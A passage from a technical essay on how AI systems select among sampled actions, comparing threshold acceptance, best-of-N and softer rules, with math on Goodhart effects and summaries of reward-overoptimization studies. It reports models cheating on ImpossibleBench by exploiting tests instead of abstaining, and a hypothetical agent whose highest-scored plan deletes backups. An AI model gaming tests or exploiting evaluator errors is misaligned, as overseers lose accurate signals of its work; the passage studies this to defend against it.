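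The pass rate f can also change when the evaluator stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with tests that only partly check correctness. They found that a model's false positive rate was strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single attempt, and concluded that resampling can't make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computing power between generating and checking answers, reports that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks. These findings seem to conflict on whether weak or strong models get more wrong answers through. Because an error rate measured with one generator may not hold for the next, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the generator changes. It also warns that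 adding more language-model judges can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers if the judges share blind spots.

### Light and heavy tails

When scores are continuous, the true value of the chosen action may or may not keep rising as the bar rises or N grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can depend on how often the evaluator makes extremely large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

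They write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and prove two results about the average of V among actions that score at least t, as t goes to infinity. They note that this could model a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable actions, which is the same as threshold acceptance with a bar at t.

**Heavy-tailed errors.** The average true value of an accepted action tends to the plain average of V, as if there had been no selection, when all of these hold:

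- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. Roughly, when two errors add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0.

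**Light-tailed errors.** The average true value of an accepted action grows without limit when all of these hold:

- X and V are independent.
- Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0, so that each further unit of error becomes ever harder to get. A bell curve satisfies this.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Errors whose tail is exactly exponential fall between the two results, since each further unit then cuts the probability by the same factor.

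How much a bar favors better actions depends on the tails of the error distribution. With a bar at 10, an action worth 2 needs an error of at least 8 to pass, and an action worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the better action is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, which is a heavy tail, the better action is only about twice as likely to pass, and with a bar at 100 it is only 6% more likely. As the bar rises in the heavy-tailed case, almost every action that passes does so because of a huge error, and the errors don't depend on the action's quality.

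In this model, selection at worst leaves the average value unchanged, even in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic. Because X and V are independent, a more valuable action is always at least as likely to pass as a less valuable one. Gaining nothing is tolerable if the proposal distribution imitates a careful person, but much less so if the system relied on selection to make an unsafe distribution safe.

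The theorems describe what happens as the bar rises without limit, so a system with a fixed bar never reaches that limit. Under best-of-N, adding samples moves the system toward it. In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues gave true value a standard deviation of 2, gave most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, and increased N from 1 to 65,536. With bell-curve errors, the true value of the selected sample rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then fell. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

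*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that capping the KL divergence can fail to limit selection when scores are heavy-tailed, because some distributions have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. One way to construct them is to take a tiny set of actions with scores above a large threshold t and raise their total probability to a small value such as c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. Neither rule here can produce this result for a fixed N or q, because both cap the density ratio.

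Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails are in two open reward models, built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger one's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On random strings of text, the results were less clear but still consistent with light tails. This is moderately reassuring, but it covers only two small models and measures the tail of the score, while the tail of the error is what matters. Sampling also gives little information about rarer outputs, and the researchers couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

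The independence assumption is more doubtful than the light tails. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice, and they give an example in which errors have light tails, average zero at every true value, and still ruin selection. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Actions with a true value between −1 and 1 get scores with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and all others get perfectly accurate scores. To score above 6, an excellent action has to be truly worth more than 6, which is about a one-in-a-billion event. A mediocre action only needs a lucky error, so more than a million mediocre actions pass for each excellent one. (The paper says that the average true value of accepted actions tends to 0 as the bar rises. It should tend to 1, since the best of the mediocre actions need the least luck, but the conclusion stands that selection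 stops paying off.)

The cloud-bill example violates independence more severely, because the evaluator's one large error is on the most harmful plan. When errors fall on the worst actions, selection can lead to far worse outcomes than no selection, whatever the shape of the tails.

### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge many thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true value of each answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used those to select answers.

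As N increased, the true value rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in true value, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the evaluator. They chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it on runs with N up to 60,000, so the match at large N was a real prediction. The curve is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For example, if the gain peaked at a KL divergence of 3 (about N = 54), it would be gone at 12 (about N = 440,000).

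Larger evaluators and more training data improved results. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger answer-generating model gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues saw that ordinary noise couldn't explain the fall. If bell-curve errors are independent of true value, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though by less than the score suggests. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on. For example, an evaluator trained on examples where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This kind of error depends on the answer's content, so it fits the view that most of the harm in practice comes from dependence between error and value. Kwa and colleagues give the same explanation for why Gao's curves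 fall even though open reward models seem to have light tails, but they add that OpenAI's models may have had heavier ones.

These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work supports the general picture. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true value, evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. As M, the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M). If the gain were proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest evaluator, √(log M) and log M were hard to tell apart, but both fit the data far better than √M or M. The pattern persisted when noise flipped about a third of the training labels.

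The theory also suggests selecting only hard enough that the KL divergence grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, N can grow as some power of the number of relevant comparisons. Raising N well beyond that risks selecting for the evaluator's errors.

Neither study tested threshold acceptance, but we can estimate how it would have done. A threshold that accepts a fraction q of actions selects scores about as high as best-of-N with N = 1.5/q. If scores are normally distributed, for example, accepting one action in ten gives an average score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-15 gives 1.74. So when true value changes smoothly toward the top, as in Gao's curves, it peaks at an acceptance rate slightly above 1/N, where N is the number of samples at which best-of-N peaks. A stricter threshold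 loses value, just as taking too many samples does. In this case, a threshold gets no more true value from a flawed evaluator than best-of-N does, but it keeps the system from moving past the peak when someone adds computing power.

### When the top score is the better choice

With an accurate evaluator, accepting any action that clears a fixed bar loses value compared with picking the top-scored one. If scores match true value and follow a bell curve, picking the best of 1,000 actions gives one 3.24 standard deviations above average. A bar that one in ten actions clears gives one 1.75 above average, and a larger budget doesn't change that.

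Argmax can work well with an imperfect evaluator. If no score is off by more than ε, then for any N the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the truly best sample, because it scores at least as high as that sample and each of the two scores is off by at most ε. Under the same assumption, accepting an action that scores at least τ only guarantees a true value of at least τ − ε.

The assumption has to hold for the actions that reach the top, and a small average error doesn't ensure that. Let ε now be the typical error, the square root of the mean squared error over the proposal distribution. Best-of-N makes each action at most N times as likely, so the chosen action's mean squared error is at most N·ε², and its typical error is at most √N × ε. With a bar that a fraction q of proposals clear, the limit is ε/√q. If the typical error over all proposals is 2 points on a 100-point scale, the chosen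 action's typical error could be as high as about 6 points for best-of-10 and 63 for best-of-1,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N can be as good as any method if the proposal distribution covers good answers well enough, but that it gets worse once N is too large. So argmax also works with an evaluator that is only accurate on average, as long as N stays small.

The case for argmax is strongest when most of the value lies in a few exceptional actions and the evaluator can recognize them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed, so a few huge gains or losses matter more than everything else. They consider clipping the reward, which means treating all results beyond some limit as equal. If best-of-N clips scores at τ and breaks ties at random, it becomes threshold acceptance whenever some action clears τ.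 Clipping protects the system from enormous errors, but the trading agent would have no reason to prefer an enormous profit to a merely good one.

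## Where to set the bar, and what to do when nothing clears it

A fixed bar holds selection pressure constant for a given proposal distribution, but someone has to decide how high to set it. The best-known answer comes from the economics of search, which weighs the chance of finding something better against the resources needed to keep looking.

### A bar set by the cost of search

Suppose each sample costs c, in the same units as the score, and the system already holds an action that scores τ. Another sample helps only if it scores above τ, so the expected gain is the average of s − τ, counting every sample below τ as zero. Sampling is worth it while that gain exceeds c. The right bar is the τ at which the two are equal:

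E[max(s − τ, 0)] = c.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended this rule, which economists already knew for identical options, to options that differ. In its example, Pandora faces closed boxes with different contents, opening fees and delays. Each box has a reservation price, the τ that solves the equation for that box, with an adjustment for delay. Pandora opens boxes from the highest reservation price down and stops when her best find exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

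In the Pandora's box problem, repeated samples from one model are identical boxes with the same reservation value, so the best policy is to sample one at a time and accept the first result that beats that value. A system that takes the first good-enough action can therefore still be maximizing something, namely the score minus a penalty for each sample.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − τ)²/2, and the bar is

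τ = 1 − √(2c).

The acceptance rate q is then √(2c).

| Cost per sample | Bar | Average samples | Average accepted score | Average search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

When sampling becomes a hundred times cheaper, the bar rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the largest density ratio goes from 10 to 100. (In both rows, the accepted score minus the search cost equals the bar. Weitzman showed that this holds in general when the supply of identical boxes is unlimited.)

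The effect is bigger when scores have a longer upper tail. For an exponential distribution with mean μ, the bar is μ·ln(μ/c) and q is c/μ, so a hundredfold fall in c makes selection a hundred times stricter. Weitzman noted that spreading out the top of the distribution raises the reservation price, while rearranging rewards below the reservation price doesn't affect it. This makes sense for real rewards but is a problem when scores contain errors. Occasional large overestimates lengthen the upper tail and raise the calculated bar, so the system searches harder for the overrated actions.

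In the cloud-bill example, if each sampled plan costs 1 point, the equation puts the bar at about 70, and 1% of accepted plans delete the backups. If each sample costs 0.01 points, the bar rises to 85, and only the plan that deletes the backups clears it. The system then draws about 1,000 samples, at a total cost of 10 points, to gain 15 points over a sound plan, which is the right decision by the scores. A bar that depends on the cost of sampling therefore isn't a safety limit, because it rises as computing gets cheaper.

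*Defining a limited satisficer*, a 2015 LessWrong post, starts from the related observation that people usually choose a satisficer's threshold after looking at how easy the goal is. The post proposes automating that step while keeping the agent's effect on the world small. A commenter described one version that keeps searching as long as search takes few resources. The commenter pointed out that such designs are optimization algorithms with different stopping conditions, so they may have the same drawbacks. Weitzman's rule fits that description. It automates the choice of threshold but doesn't limit the agent's effect on the world.

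### Learning the bar from samples

Weitzman's equation requires the score distribution, which nobody knows in advance for a new prompt. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi estimate it during sampling:

1. Draw a minimum number of answers and score them.
2. Fit an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores, after a transformation.
3. Use the fit to estimate the 99th percentile of scores for this prompt, which serves as the benchmark.
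4. Convert each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer. The chance is 1 at or above the benchmark and lower below it.
5. Calculate Weitzman's bar for the converted scores, using a deliberately high estimate of the upper tail.
6. If the best answer so far clears the bar, return it. Otherwise draw another answer and go back to step 2.

(They call the converted score an "acceptance rate", which is unrelated to q.) As a useful side effect, the conversion in step 4 keeps the bar from rising above the benchmark, however cheap sampling gets, because every answer at or above the benchmark counts as 1. If the estimates are accurate, at least 1% of samples always pass. This limit on optimization pressure comes from the choice of percentile and would disappear if the algorithm used raw scores.

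Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, two standard datasets for evaluating chat models. They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, and generated 960 answers for each combination. The adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer samples to match the average converted score of best-of-N, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. With equal budgets, it found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons in most of the cost settings tested, counting a tie as half a win.

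The same reward model chose and graded the answers, so these results show reduced computation but don't measure the answers' true value. An algorithm that was faster at finding answers the reward model overrates would look just as good.

*BEACON* (2025) describes a Bayesian version, which updates its estimates of the mean and spread of the scores after each sample and stops when the expected gain from another sample no longer justifies drawing it. More uncertainty about the scores leads to more sampling.

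### Absolute and percentile bars

An absolute bar is a fixed score, such as 80, while a percentile bar is a fixed rank, such as the top 1% of answers to the same prompt. The choice matters because scores vary widely from task to task.

Suppose scores on each task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points and the bar is 80. On a task where the average score is 75, 16% of samples pass, and the largest density ratio is about 6. On a harder task with an average of 65, only 0.135% pass, and the ratio is about 740. The same bar therefore applies more than a hundred times as much pressure to the harder task. Good actions also tend to be rarer on hard tasks, so by the false-acceptance formula, a larger share of the actions that pass are bad.

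A percentile bar accepts the same fraction q of plans on every task. If it accepts the top 1%, the largest density ratio is 100 whether the task is easy or hard. But some plans always pass, even when every plan the model can produce is bad.

An absolute bar therefore sets the minimum score the system will accept, while a percentile bar controls how strongly it selects for high scores. A designer who wants both can keep the absolute bar and limit the number of attempts, but then needs to decide what the system does if no attempt clears the bar.

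### When nothing passes

The chance that K independent samples all miss the bar is (1 − q)ᴷ. With the bar at 80 and a budget of 20 samples, all of them miss 3% of the time on the easier task above and 97% of the time on the harder one. On hard tasks, the rule for what to do when every sample misses matters more than where the bar is set.

| Response to failure | Acceptance rate q | Share of accepted actions that are bad |
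|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Unchanged | Unchanged for each task, with few acceptances on hard tasks |
| Ask a person | Unchanged for the automatic check | Depends on how often the person approves bad actions |
| Lower the bar | Rises | Depends on how good the newly admitted actions are |
| Keep sampling | Unchanged | Unchanged for each task, but can rise across a mix of tasks |
| Explain the failure to the model | Changes with each attempt | Earlier error rates no longer predict it |

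Abstaining gives the strongest guarantee. Over K attempts, the probability that the system returns a passing action a is p(a) × [1 − (1 − q)ᴷ]/q. This is never more than K·p(a), so Taylor's harm bound holds with a factor of K however high the bar is, provided that abstaining does no harm. In the cloud-bill example with the bar at 90, unlimited attempts always end in deleted backups, while abstaining after ten failed attempts reduces the chance of that to 1%.

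Weitzman's model includes abstention as a fallback reward that Pandora can always collect. If the fallback is worth more than every box's reservation price, she shouldn't open any.

**Asking a person** gives them a harder mix of tasks than the workload as a whole. In the mixed workload from earlier, half the tasks have 20% good proposals and the other half have 0.1%. After ten failed attempts, 88% of the tasks that reach the person are hard ones. On those, only about one rejected plan in 10,000 is good, so it is better to ask the person to change the task or write a plan than to choose the best-looking reject.

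**Lowering the bar** reduces the pressure, and Simon's satisficer does this when satisfactory options are scarce. If the system lowers the bar over a fixed batch until one candidate passes, it picks the highest-scoring candidate. This is exactly best-of-N, so the harm bound is a factor of N. The drawback is lower quality. In the cloud-bill example with a bar of 70, if the batch contained only tidying plans, the system would choose one of them.

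**Sampling until something passes** leaves the share of bad actions unchanged for each task, as the false-acceptance formula implies. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the consequences for a chain of steps. Let s be the chance that one attempt passes and b the chance that it passes and is wrong. Each step commits a wrong action with probability b/s, so a chain of n steps contains at least one error with probability

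1 − (1 − b/s)ⁿ.

On the easier half of the mixed workload, b/s is the 4.3% calculated earlier. This is tolerable for a single step, but a 20-step task goes wrong 58% of the time. Requiring two passes from checks that err independently would cut b/s to 0.05% and the 20-step failure rate to about 1%, and would take about six proposals per step instead of five. Most of this improvement depends on the checks being independent, because two checks with the same blind spot would pass the same bad actions.

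### When the model learns why it failed

Agents that write code usually read the error message and revise instead of retrying blindly. This often helps, but it changes the distribution of proposed actions, so a fixed bar no longer applies a fixed amount of selection pressure.

Suppose that in the cloud-bill example the system tells the model that its tidying plan saved too little. The model's next proposals might be 50% tidying, 45% sound savings and 5% deleting backups. The bar at 70 now passes half of samples, and one accepted plan in ten deletes the backups, which is 100 times the original rate of 0.1%. The selection looks gentle because the density ratio relative to the new proposals is only 2, but most of the shift toward deleting backups came from the message, so an operator who monitors only q would think the system had become safer.

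Training on past results permanently changes the distribution of actions a model proposes. If a developer retrains a model to copy the actions that passed an absolute bar, and the copy is perfect, every new proposal passes and further rounds change nothing. A percentile bar rises with the model, so three rounds of keeping the top tenth select the top thousandth of the original distribution. Real training also generalizes beyond its examples, so the new model may propose actions that the original would almost never have produced, and neither kind of bar limits how much more likely those actions become.

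*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent repeatedly repairs one answer. The agent could make up to five repairs, and a verifier voted eight times on each answer. In the main stress test, a 3-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems with a deliberately mismatched prompt.

| Rule | Final answers that were correct | Average repairs |
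|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when a majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of eight votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |

The rule in the last row ignores the votes and keeps repairing even after the verifier has accepted, so its collapse isn't evidence against a bar. The two middle rows are more informative. There, the stricter bar gave worse answers because it sent more correct answers back for repairs, which often broke them. Repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of the 500 problems, and the majority vote accepted 24% of those damaging repairs.

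According to Wu and colleagues, if a repair fixes a wrong answer with probability x and breaks a right one with probability y, another round helps on average only while the chance that the current answer is right is below x/(x + y). They measured this boundary at 95% in a favorable setting and 29% in a stress setting. In the favorable setting, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy fell steadily in six of their eight settings, but most of those six were deliberately difficult tests with small models, so they don't show how often repair lowers accuracy in ordinary use.

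The researchers also compared repair with independent resampling in a longer run. Repair raised accuracy from 45% to 87% in two rounds, but after they introduced the mismatched prompt at round three, accuracy fell to 12% by round six. Accuracy with resampling stayed between 47% and 85%. They attribute the damage to repeatedly rewriting the same answer.

Wu and colleagues warn that the pass rate can keep rising while accuracy falls. In their model, the pass rate is f + (t − f)·Q, where Q is the share of answers that are right, t is the chance that a right answer passes, and f is the chance that a wrong one does. If the verifier is better than chance (t > f), the pass rate and accuracy can move in opposite directions only if t or f changes during the loop. That is a real possibility when each revision responds to the verifier's last objection.

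*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests the worst case, in which no proposal is good. The tests in its coding tasks contradict the instructions, so a solution can pass only by exploiting the tests, and the only right outcome is to abstain. The researchers expected more cheating on complex tasks, but models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that cheating on a hard task still requires understanding a large codebase. Strong results on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model will stop when it should.

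*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a method that keeps its guarantee however the proposer adapts to past feedback, though it needs labeled data. The method computes an e-value for each proposal, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200. If a run has up to 20 rounds and the system accepts only at 200 or above, the chance that it stops on a wrong proposal is at most 20/200, or 10%. Keeping that 10% limit over more rounds requires a higher threshold in each round.

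The e-value comes from comparing the current scores with the scores of wrong proposals at the same round of past labeled runs, where someone has checked the proposals against the truth. The e-value can't exceed the number of those wrong proposals plus one, so a requirement of 200 needs at least 199 of them for every round. Hegazy and colleagues use further labeled runs to relax the requirement where they can. The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is no longer true once a developer retrains the proposer. It limits how often a wrong action gets through but not how much damage that action does.

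### Several bars at once

An action may have to clear several bars, for example on cost, legality and reliability. Each bar can look lenient while the combination is strict. If three bars each pass half of all proposals independently, only one in eight clears all three, and far fewer do if the objectives conflict. The relevant q is the chance of clearing every bar together, which a designer has to measure directly.

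SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, maximizes one objective and only requires the others to clear a bar. To choose the bar for harmlessness, the researchers sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge whether each was harmless. They set the bar at −12 because GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

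SITAlign steers the model as it writes. At each step, it considers ten candidate tokens (pieces of text), estimates how the finished answer would score on each objective, and raises the probability of tokens with a high weighted total. A secondary objective gets no weight if its bar would be met anyway. A penalty keeps the token probabilities close to the original model's. The bars apply to the expected score over the possible continuations, so an individual answer can fall below them.

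The tests compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of both objectives, using three pairs: helpfulness with a bar on harmlessness, helpfulness with a bar on humor, and summary quality with a bar on faithfulness. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher with the harmlessness bar and about 10% higher with the humor bar. The weighted-sum method did better on the secondary objectives, as we would expect, since it keeps optimizing them. Raising SITAlign's bar improved the secondary objective at first, but the improvement leveled off while helpfulness kept falling.

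GPT-4 helped set the harmlessness bar and also graded the answers, so the results show a better trade-off according to GPT-4. They don't test whether SITAlign resists reward hacking, and the researchers leave the question of whether satisficing reduces overoptimization to future work. SITAlign optimizes the secondary scores less hard but still maximizes helpfulness, so it can still exploit any flaw in the helpfulness score.

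## Intermediate selection rules and their test results

Several rules fall between accepting any action that scores above a threshold and taking the top-scored one. They use more of the score than a threshold does but rely less on its highest values than picking the top score does. Researchers have tested some of them on true outcomes, mainly to see whether they avoid the drop in true value that occurs with best-of-N when N is large.

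### A lottery weighted by score

Soft best-of-N replaces the argmax with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw N actions from the proposal distribution and score them.
2. Give each action the weight e^(λs), where s is its score and λ is a setting that the designer chooses.
3. Pick one action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

At λ = 0 every sampled action has the same chance, so there is no selection. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

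Unlike a bar, the lottery responds to how far one score exceeds another. In the cloud-bill example, suppose λ is 0.1 per point and N is very large. A plan that scores 95 gets 4.5 times the weight of a plan that scores 80. The system picks minor tidying 14% of the time, sound savings 83% and deleting the backups 3.7%, and loses about $10,300 on average. The bar at 70 accepts the backup plan only 1% of the time and gains $4,900 on average, because the extra 15 points don't affect its choice.

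Like a fixed bar, soft best-of-N with quantile scores limits how much selection pressure extra computing power can add. The largest density ratio levels off at roughly λ as N grows, so with λ = 10 it is about 10 for a thousand samples or a million. Raw scores weaken this protection because an overrated action's weight grows exponentially with the size of the error.

With many samples, soft best-of-N approximates the smooth, exponential rule that is best under a cap on the KL divergence. Following that rule exactly is impractical for a language model, because each step would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Khalaf and colleagues propose a cheap approximation called Best-of-Poisson:

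1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1.
2. Run best-of-N with that number as N.

The Poisson distribution is the standard one for counts of independent random events, and adding 1 to the draw guarantees at least one sample. The chosen action's quantile is below u with probability u·e^(−μ(1−u)), which gives a density of (1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)). Khalaf and colleagues calculated that the KL divergence is at most about 0.007 above the minimum for the same average score. But μ sets both the number of samples and the selection pressure, so a larger budget pushes Best-of-Poisson toward high scores, as it does best-of-N.

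### Does true value turn only once?

Each of these rules has a setting that controls how strongly it selects, and the designer wants the setting with the highest true value. That setting is easy to find if true value rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as selection strengthens, expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The main condition is that a stronger setting always shifts probability toward higher scores. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson both meet this condition.

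Their proof starts from the slope of the expected true value, which is the average of each action's true value times the rate at which strengthening changes its log-probability. For best-of-N, that rate is 1/N + ln u, where u is the action's quantile. It changes sign once, from negative at low quantiles to positive at high ones. By a theorem of Samuel Karlin, this kind of averaging can't add sign changes.

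The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded pattern of true value. Suppose an answer's true value depends on its score quantile as follows:

| Score quantile | True value |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0 |
| 50% to 99% | 1 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 1 |

Under best-of-N, the expected true value is 0.99ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ + 1 − 0.9999ᴺ. It rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to about 0.05 near N = 460, and then climbs back toward 1, so it changes direction twice. The proof has a gap because Karlin's theorem applies to averages of a fixed function, whereas the rate 1/N + ln u changes with N.

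The narrower version given earlier, for a v(u) that changes direction at most once, does hold. Integrating by parts shows that the slope of the expected true value with respect to N is the integral of v′(u)·(−ln u)·uᴺ, where v′(u) is the slope of v(u). Karlin's theorem applies because the factor v′(u)·(−ln u) doesn't depend on N. Measured curves such as those of Gao and colleagues have a single peak, but a designer can't assume one for a new evaluator, particularly if its mistakes are confined to a narrow band of scores.

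### Tuning the strength with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the method that Khalaf and colleagues built on this theorem. It finds the turning point in four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers that have both a score and a trusted measurement of true value.
2. Replace each score with its quantile.
3. Use these pairs to estimate the slope of the expected true value at any given strength.
4. Search for the strength at which the slope is zero, using a standard root-finding method.

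For soft best-of-N, the slope is the average covariance, within each batch, between the true value and the score quantile of the chosen answer. Raising λ therefore improves the expected true value as long as, among the answers likely to be chosen, those with higher scores still tend to be better.

The trusted measurements could come from a stronger model acting as judge, or from a reward model too expensive to run on every answer. These measurements are scarcest at the top of the score range, where the damage occurs. If the designer has 1,000 measured answers, only about one of them is in the top thousandth, which matters a great deal to best-of-1,000. When v(u) changes direction more than once, the method can also stop at a trough, so the designer should look at the whole curve. The researchers say that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to soft best-of-N and that their estimates for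 it were numerically unstable.

The researchers ran two experiments. In the controlled one, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the summaries' true values. The researchers made the evaluator agree with the true values except in a top slice, where they reversed the relationship. The slice held between 5% and 20% of the summaries, depending on the run. A run succeeded when the chosen summary's true value was at least 10% above that of a randomly chosen one.

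Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson both improved at first and then got worse. Soft best-of-N with the best λ did better. Even when only the top 5% of answers had reversed scores, it beat best-of-N by about 10% from around 50 samples onward. This is close to the best case for a softer rule, because the researchers put the errors among the top-scored answers, which are the ones best-of-N picks.

The other experiment used evaluators whose errors arose from training. The researchers trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. In half of the conditions they flipped 25% of the labels. They then applied the selection rules to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where true value rose and then fell, tuning N, μ or λ was enough to reach the peak. Where the evaluator's scores conflicted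 with true value throughout, the best λ was 0, meaning no selection at all.

In both experiments, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best settings. The results therefore show how much a well-tuned rule can gain, but not how well someone could tune it without knowing the true reward.

### Why large N hurts, and a bar with graded acceptance

Huang and colleagues explain the decline of best-of-N by the fact that N has two jobs. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is in the batch, and they also make it likelier that a badly overrated one is. Leaving out constants, their bound on the shortfall from an ideal policy is the sum of two terms:

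C/N (times a logarithmic factor) + √N × ε.

Here ε is the evaluator's typical error over the proposal distribution, and C measures how rarely the model produces the ideal policy's answers. If that policy picks evenly among correct answers and 5% of samples are correct, C is 20. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases.

The second term is the limit found earlier on the chosen action's typical error. An evaluator can come close to this limit if all of its error falls on rare answers. Suppose it overrates one answer in 100 by 20 points and scores the rest perfectly. Its mean squared error is 400/100 = 4, so its typical error is only 2 points. But a batch of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and when it does, best-of-100 will often choose one.

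When N balances the two terms, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't guarantee a better rate in general. The best possible rule achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and C.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits selection through a separate setting, β, and leaves N to control only the amount of computing:

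1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the bar τ at which the average of max(s − τ, 0) over those answers equals β.
3. Go through the answers one at a time. Reject any answer below the bar, and accept any other with probability (s − τ)/(R − τ), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return a fresh sample without any selection.

The equation in step 2 is the one in Weitzman's search rule, with β in place of the cost of a sample. The designer chooses β, so unlike Weitzman's bar, this one doesn't rise when computing gets cheaper. Among actions above the bar, the rule favors higher scores only in proportion to how far they exceed it. A larger β lowers the bar and makes the selection gentler.

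This is the closest of the tested rules to threshold acceptance. The table compares five rules when each can make an action at most about ten times as likely, assuming that scores are uniform between 0 and 1. (For Huang's rule, β = 0.02 puts the bar at 0.8.)

| Rule | Setting | Mean quantile | KL divergence | Does a bigger budget raise the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold acceptance | q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.30 | No |
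| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.02 | 0.933 | 1.80 | No |
| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 9 | 0.901 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Soft best-of-N, many samples | λ = 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 | No |

At this setting the plain bar selects most strongly, as Taylor's theorem implies. Adding samples does not change the selection pressure of the two bars or the soft lottery.

For InferenceTimePessimism, the bound on the shortfall is √C × ε + β·C + ε²/β, again without constants. It holds for every N above roughly R/β samples, so drawing more samples can't weaken the guarantee. True value can still decline with N if the rule does better than the bound at smaller N. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √C × ε, but the designer seldom knows ε or C.

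Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on two sets of harder questions. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single unselected answer, with a budget of 8,192 samples. OASST is the smallest of their four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is the largest.

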